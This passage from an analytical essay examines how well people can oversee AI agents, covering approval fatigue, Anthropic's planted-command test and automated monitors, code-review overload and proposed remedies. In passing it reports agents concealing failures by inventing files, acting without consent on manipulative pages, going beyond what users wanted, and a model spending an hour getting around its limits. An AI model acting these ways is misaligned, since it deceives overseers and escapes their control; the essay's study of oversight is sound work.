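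An employer could therefore keep using a 2027 hiring system for years without meeting Article 14, as long as its design didn't change much. The amendment also narrows the product group. AI that only assists users or makes a product more convenient no longer counts as a safety component. The amendment adds no oversight duties for agents and mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that will inspect high-risk systems.

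### Rules for oversight that people can't carry out

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. If people can't catch an algorithm's errors, requiring them to oversee it makes it look safer without making it safer. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm and escape scrutiny by pointing to the official who checks it, when it would otherwise have had to defend the algorithm.

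Green wrote about government algorithms before today's agents existed, but his objection probably applies more strongly to agents, since an official who struggles to judge one risk score will find it harder to judge a run of 200 actions. There is considerable evidence that overseers miss errors, though how many depends on how much they have to check and how quickly.

The Act's treatment of automation bias is an example of what he has in mind. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the bias, but a recruiter who knows about it will still accept most of an agent's rankings if her employer gives her so many applicants that she has 20 seconds for each. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

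Green objects to using an official's oversight as a reason to adopt a flawed algorithm. Defenders of oversight can reply that removing the official would leave the agency with the same algorithm and nobody to stop it from wrongly cutting off a family's benefits. This supports having an overseer, but it doesn't answer Green's objection. An agency can accept both points by deciding whether the algorithm is good enough without counting on the official to catch its errors, and then still giving her the power to refuse its decisions.

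The agency could also rely on her if it had evidence that she catches the errors. Green accepts that effective oversight might be a reasonable compromise, so his objection depends on whether oversight works, which researchers can test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers ways to check compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on how well oversight works.

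A checklist can confirm that a hiring system has a stop button and a manual on automation bias. To find out whether recruiters overrule the right rankings, a tester would have to slip faulty rankings in among ordinary ones, at the recruiters' normal workload, and count how many of the faulty ones they overrule. The tester should also count the sound rankings they overrule, because a recruiter who rejects everything would catch every fault. If the recruiters miss most of the faulty rankings, the employer can't cite their oversight as a safeguard and should use the system only if it is fair enough to use without them.

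## When the person cannot keep up

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on people who approve a coding agent's commands and reported it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

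The third condition for the joint zone is that the person can follow the run and redirect it in time. Most of the testers failed it, even though they were at the screen and the software was waiting for their answer. A person who cannot keep up makes the run slower and more expensive without making it much safer. In the earlier approval example, a reviewer who refused 70% of harmful actions was worth asking if such an action would cost more than about $1,700. If she refuses only 13.6%, the threshold rises to about $8,800.

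Suppose the billing agent asks the engineer to approve a command that deletes a table of old prices. She can fail to stop a harmful deletion for several reasons. If she has already approved 60 harmless commands, she may click without reading, which is approval fatigue. She may read the command and have doubts but assume that the agent has checked, which is automation bias. She may be willing to object but not know that the agent switched from the test database to the live one 20 steps ago, which is a loss of situation awareness. Or she may know which database it is but no longer remember that refunds depend on that table, which is a loss of skill that rest won't restore.

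### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and warns that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. By August 2026, the figure had risen to 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. If 5 in every 100 commands deserve refusal, a careful reviewer who refuses exactly those five approves 95%. A reviewer who refuses five at random also approves 95%, but has almost no control over the agent. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because newer models may propose fewer commands worth refusing.

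The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, so they still exercise some judgement. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, so this gap doesn't measure attention either. We can learn more from people's settings. As of June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules broad enough to let practically any command run without a prompt, apparently because they had decided the prompts weren't worth answering.

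The test with planted commands avoids the ambiguity because the right answer is known. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers who had seen few prompts also approved the command. Some may not have understood it, and others may not have cared because nothing of their own was at risk. People working on their own code would probably do better, but the test can't measure how much better.

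Anthropic ran its automated check on the same commands, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%). These included nearly all the commands that the testers caught. The testers caught only six of the 116 that the check missed, so a person and the check together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check would have refused in the same test. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous. An engineer might do much better than the check at spotting a harmless-looking command that applies the wrong rate to yearly customers, because she knows what the company promised them.

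Data from real use points the same way but is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

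### Bainbridge's irony

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of automation* (1983). The more an automated system does by itself, the less its operator practises the work and the less she knows about what is going on. But she still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong, and by then she is poorly prepared.

Suppose the engineer gives an agent five billing tasks a week. If it fails at one in five, she repairs billing code every week and stays in practice. If it fails at one in 500, she does this only about once every two years, and the repair will probably be harder than average, since the agent could handle everything else.

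The better agent can still produce better results, even if the person rescues a smaller share of its failures. Suppose she rescues 90% of the first agent's failures but only 10% of the second's. With the first agent, 2% of tasks still end badly, compared with 0.18% with the second. The company is better off with the second agent unless its remaining failures are, on average, more than about 11 times as costly as the first agent's. Bainbridge's argument is therefore a reason not to count on the person as a safeguard, and only sometimes a reason to automate less.

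### From tired overseers to badly trained agents

In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Testing before release and review of the output both miss errors, so a person has to judge an agent's actions during the run.
2. This is very demanding work. The person has to follow plans, tool calls and results that appear faster than she can read them, while also trying to get her own job done. The agent's account of what it did may be misleading.
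3. People under this kind of load rely on quick, habitual judgement, and they find it hard to switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task. Frequent approval requests strengthen the habit.
4. Over time, people who delegate the work lose practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it.
5. They therefore become worse overseers while companies give agents more independence.
6. If developers train later agents on these people's approvals, the agents may learn to win approval instead of doing the work well.

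Approvals from tired people can create a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they often evaluate agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users disapprove. A tired person may approve a plan because its explanation reads smoothly. If developers count that approval as a success in training, the next model will tend to produce more confident summaries and simpler plans. Tired people will then approve even more, because these are easier to skim.

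Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how weak the training signal could become. Users approved 97% of ordinary commands, and testers approved 86% of dangerous ones. If a developer rewarded an agent for each approval, a safe command would earn a reward only 11 percentage points more often than a dangerous one, and late in a session only about two points more often. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different groups of people. Still, an agent might well gain more from writing a persuasive summary than from avoiding the dangerous command.

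Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and they give no example of an agent that became worse this way. The nearest evidence is that people prefer chatbots that agree with them, and that some agents conceal failures, for example by inventing a file they couldn't obtain. Neither finding shows that approvals from tired people made an agent worse. A developer can also reward a coding agent for passing tests, which doesn't require a tired person's approval. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and worry that this removes human correction. But it should also weaken the loop, because fewer approvals from tired people would reach the training data.

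### What the argument borrows from other fields

The paper argues for a position and reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence about agents is thinner than its conclusion suggests:

| Claim | Evidence about people using agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People stop reading requests | Users' and vendors' accounts of approval fatigue | Repeated alerts in medical software |
| People accept wrong output | Developers who trust an agent's plan or passing tests | Experiments with automated advice and chatbots |
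| People lose track | Developers who feel distant from the code they must review | Research on operators of automated systems |
| Skills fade | Mostly users' own reports | Studies of automation and of AI-assisted writing |
| Training makes this worse | Agents that conceal failures, a related problem | People's preference for agreeable chatbots |

The findings about attention probably also apply to people supervising AI agents. A programmer approving her fortieth command of the day faces a similar problem to a doctor dismissing her fortieth alert, and Anthropic's test supports the comparison.

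The claim about skill is less certain. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. The study didn't measure whether they could still find a mistake in an essay, much less in an agent's run. People who steer an agent also keep practising some parts of the job. Sumner spent three hours working out how each pattern in Bun's code should look in Rust, and probably learned from it. If the skills that fade are the ones a person needs to catch errors, the loss would be serious, since Anthropic found that experts were much more likely than novices to rescue a session in trouble.

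Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. But people seem to have adapted already by scrutinising plans more than commands, and by moving from approving actions to interrupting the agent as they gain experience. It isn't clear that these habits are safe, but they are more than passive decline.

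Mitchell and colleagues point out that an explanation only works if someone reads it critically, and that a fluent one can increase misplaced trust. This is their reply to another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, though they accept that better tools would help. Their argument is stronger here, because a longer log doesn't help someone who has stopped reading the short one.

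### Watching an agent on a manipulative web page

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested human supervision of agents faced with dark patterns. These are web designs that manipulate people into choices they didn't intend, such as a box that is already ticked or a fee that appears only at checkout. Using 16 types of dark pattern, the study first tested six agents, including OpenAI's Operator and an agent built on GPT-4o. It then compared the best agent with people working alone and with people supervising it. The supervisors could watch the agent, override it and let it resume.

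The agents often failed to notice the manipulative designs. Even when an agent mentioned one in its written reasoning, it tended to put finishing the task first. In one case, the GPT-4o agent was subscribing to a content creator, assumed that consent to personalised advertising was required, and gave it without asking. People fell for the designs too, usually out of habit or through mental shortcuts.

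Supervised agents avoided more of the tricks than unsupervised ones, though they still fell for some. The supervisors therefore added some control, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Mitchell and colleagues. But even though they were watching only one agent do short tasks, which is about as easy as supervision gets, their mental load went up and they suffered from attentional tunnelling, focusing so narrowly on one thing that they missed others.

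Tunnelling is a particular problem with designs like the pre-ticked box. The agent consents by leaving the box ticked, so there is no action for the person to approve. She has to notice the box herself, on a part of the page the agent isn't using. Approval requests therefore do little to prevent harmful omissions, however carefully she reads them.

The agents were built on models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may recognise more of the tricks. That would reduce the benefit of supervision, but people would still find it hard to watch a whole page while following the agent's clicks.

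### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

People also struggle to keep up when they review finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

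The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and reviews changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
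| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were doing more reviewing than before, although the percentages don't show it. If all the figures start from early 2025, then for every 100 pull requests at that time, people commented on 39. By the end there were 310, and people commented on about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The company seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful human attention for reviews.

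It is less clear that the code got worse. If more poor changes were being merged, developers should have had to undo more of them, but the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or people who approved changes without comment had never caught much. He and colleagues read the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that this measure could miss security problems, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Developers may also be slower to undo a change that nobody has read closely.

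Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, which this measure doesn't capture. If people stop reading each other's changes, fewer of them will know enough to step in later, and a whole team can lose situation awareness this way while its numbers still look good.

Human review also caused delay. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, and drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have been more thorough, or the changes may simply have waited in a queue. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, because the developers weren't randomly assigned to use it and the company decided which changes to label.

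The company had almost ideal conditions for adopting AI, including unlimited use of the tools, so other companies may reach the limit later. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic too.

### A billion decisions in a month

Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for about 17,000 people at 160 hours each.

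The problem is the number of agents a person has to check, not the speed of each one. If the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform made all of those decisions and ran around the clock, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. If checking a decision takes ten seconds, a person overseeing one agent would have 70 seconds to spare each time, and a person overseeing eight would have none. Ten seconds is enough only if she already understands what the agent is doing, and with eight agents she would have to keep eight unrelated projects in her head.

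Anthropic therefore has software do nearly all of the checking, in stages. Mint reports that in August the monitor that checks actions beforehand blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the system that reviews records afterwards flags one or two per thousand. Further automated review narrows these to the 50 or so cases a week that reach people. If the published rates are right, people see about one record in one or two million.

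There is too much for people to review everything, but they could review more than 50 cases. Spending ten minutes on each blocked action would take about 22 full-time staff, and spending five minutes on each flagged record would take about 210. A large company could afford either. Sending only 50 cases to people is therefore a choice about how much human review is worth paying for. However, the test with planted commands suggests that 210 people reading flagged records all day would miss a great deal.

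None of these figures measures how much the monitors miss. A low block rate could mean the agents behave well or the monitor allows too much. To find out, people could check a random sample of the decisions the monitor allowed, but finding rare harms would take a huge sample. If reviewers read three million decisions without making a mistake and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still be one in a million, or about 1,000 harmful decisions a month. At ten seconds per decision, that sample would take 52 people a month to review. It takes less work to plant known bad actions and count how many the monitors stop.

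The figures are also Anthropic's own. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices and report incidents. These evaluators would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

### Whether this is still steering

Most of this system doesn't steer the agent. When the monitor blocks an action, the effect is the same as when a person refuses one, and the agent's goal doesn't change. The people who read the 50 cases see them after the actions have happened, sometimes after the run has ended. They can halt an agent that is still running, but usually they can only investigate and change the rules for later runs.

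Changing the rules can count as steering if the change reaches agents that are still working. Sumner did this when he told his reviewing agents to reject long excuses for workarounds, and the code changed within hours. He never saw most of the agents' individual actions, but he steered the whole group by finding a pattern in its mistakes. People who read 50 serious cases a week could do the same if the cases show a pattern and someone has the authority to act on it.

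The 50 cases also don't represent all human involvement at Anthropic. The researcher who gave an agent its task may correct it several times a day, and the monitoring figures don't count those corrections. She wants a good experiment and will notice if the agent tests the wrong idea, but she is less likely to notice that it has picked up a password it doesn't need. So the monitors can take over some of the watching for dangerous actions without replacing the person who knows what the work is for.

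### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues propose about two dozen measures to keep overseers alert and competent. Many come from research on other systems, and a few are new. They recommend using several together because no single measure addresses every way a person can fail.

Deliberate friction makes the person think before she can approve an action. She might have to write down what she expects before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change her mind. This counters automation bias because she forms her own view first. The idea comes from research on how people use AI advice, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. Friction also takes time. If an agent makes 40 tool calls per run, 30 seconds of thought on each would take 20 minutes. Asking only about actions that can't be undone, roughly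 one every three runs, would reduce the average to about ten seconds per run.

Another option is to ask people about larger units of work, such as a plan or a complete set of changes. The 39% rejection rate for plans is the best sign that people pay attention to these requests. It doesn't show whether they reject the right plans, and an agent may depart from a plan after one surprising test result. The engineer's approval would be more useful if software alerted her when the run no longer matched what she had approved.

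Breaks and rotation deal with fatigue. Anthropic's test supports them to some extent, since testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after many prompts. But even if fatigue explains the whole decline, a company that replaced its reviewers before they tired would still catch only about 17%.

To preserve her skill, the engineer might fix one bug in ten without the agent, and a new colleague might do so more often. The case for this practice rests mainly on evidence that people in other fields lose skills they don't use. A company could test it with agents by randomly assigning some engineers to regular unaided practice and, after six months, planting faults in agents' work to see which group finds more. Without such a test, a manager can't tell whether one bug in ten is too much practice or far too little.

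Planted errors can also serve as a routine check. Twenty are usually enough to tell a reviewer who catches half from one who catches one in seven. It is also a warning sign if a reviewer spends less and less time on each request, or takes no longer over complex actions than over simple ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring amounts to workplace surveillance, and that an employer could turn it into a performance target. A reviewer who wants a good score may then hunt for planted errors and ignore problems that don't look like them.

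A company can also stop rewarding people for skipping review. In the study by He and colleagues, the target was the number of merged pull requests, so a reviewer who held up a bad one lowered that number. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a person, and tracking the code that nobody reads. Mitchell and colleagues would also not let anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved serve as its overseer. This is hard to arrange when the overseer is the user, who usually wants the work finished.

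### Setting limits and judging outcomes

These remedies mostly try to make people better at approving actions. The alternative is to stop asking for approval and have a person decide beforehand what the agent may do, let software enforce those limits, and judge the result. Anthropic moved in this direction in August 2026, when it made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the person. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

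The check's mistakes are a good reason to have people set limits. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic ran it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed changes doesn't obviously include permission to overwrite their history. The engineer could prevent that mistake with a one-sentence instruction before the run. Only she knows whether she consents, so her attention is more useful at that point than at the fortieth prompt.

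However, limits only cover what someone thought of. AISI hadn't seen a clear need to tell its agents to leave outsiders alone. Agents can also get around the limits they have, and OpenAI's research model spent an hour doing so. Writing a good limit also takes the kind of knowledge that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. Someone who has never repaired a billing system may not know that deleting old prices will break refunds.

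People can also fall behind when they judge outcomes. The company that He and colleagues studied already relied on people to judge finished work, and they ended up commenting on one pull request in five. Having people judge results instead of approving actions helps only if judging each result takes much less time than following the run. That depends on the task. Bun's tests let Sumner judge a million lines of code that he couldn't read. In the research projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the original authors needed expert knowledge to see that the agents had given up on their ideas too early.

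The engineer's billing fault falls between the two. She can tell the agent to charge by the day, leave the tax code alone and change nothing in the live database. She can also take 30 old invoices, work out by hand what each customer should have paid, and keep the answers where the agent can't read them. If the new code gets all 30 right, she will have learned more than she would from approving 40 commands, without having to follow the run. Even then, the code could have a fault that affects up to about one customer in ten, so she should include some awkward cases, such as an upgrade on the last day of February.
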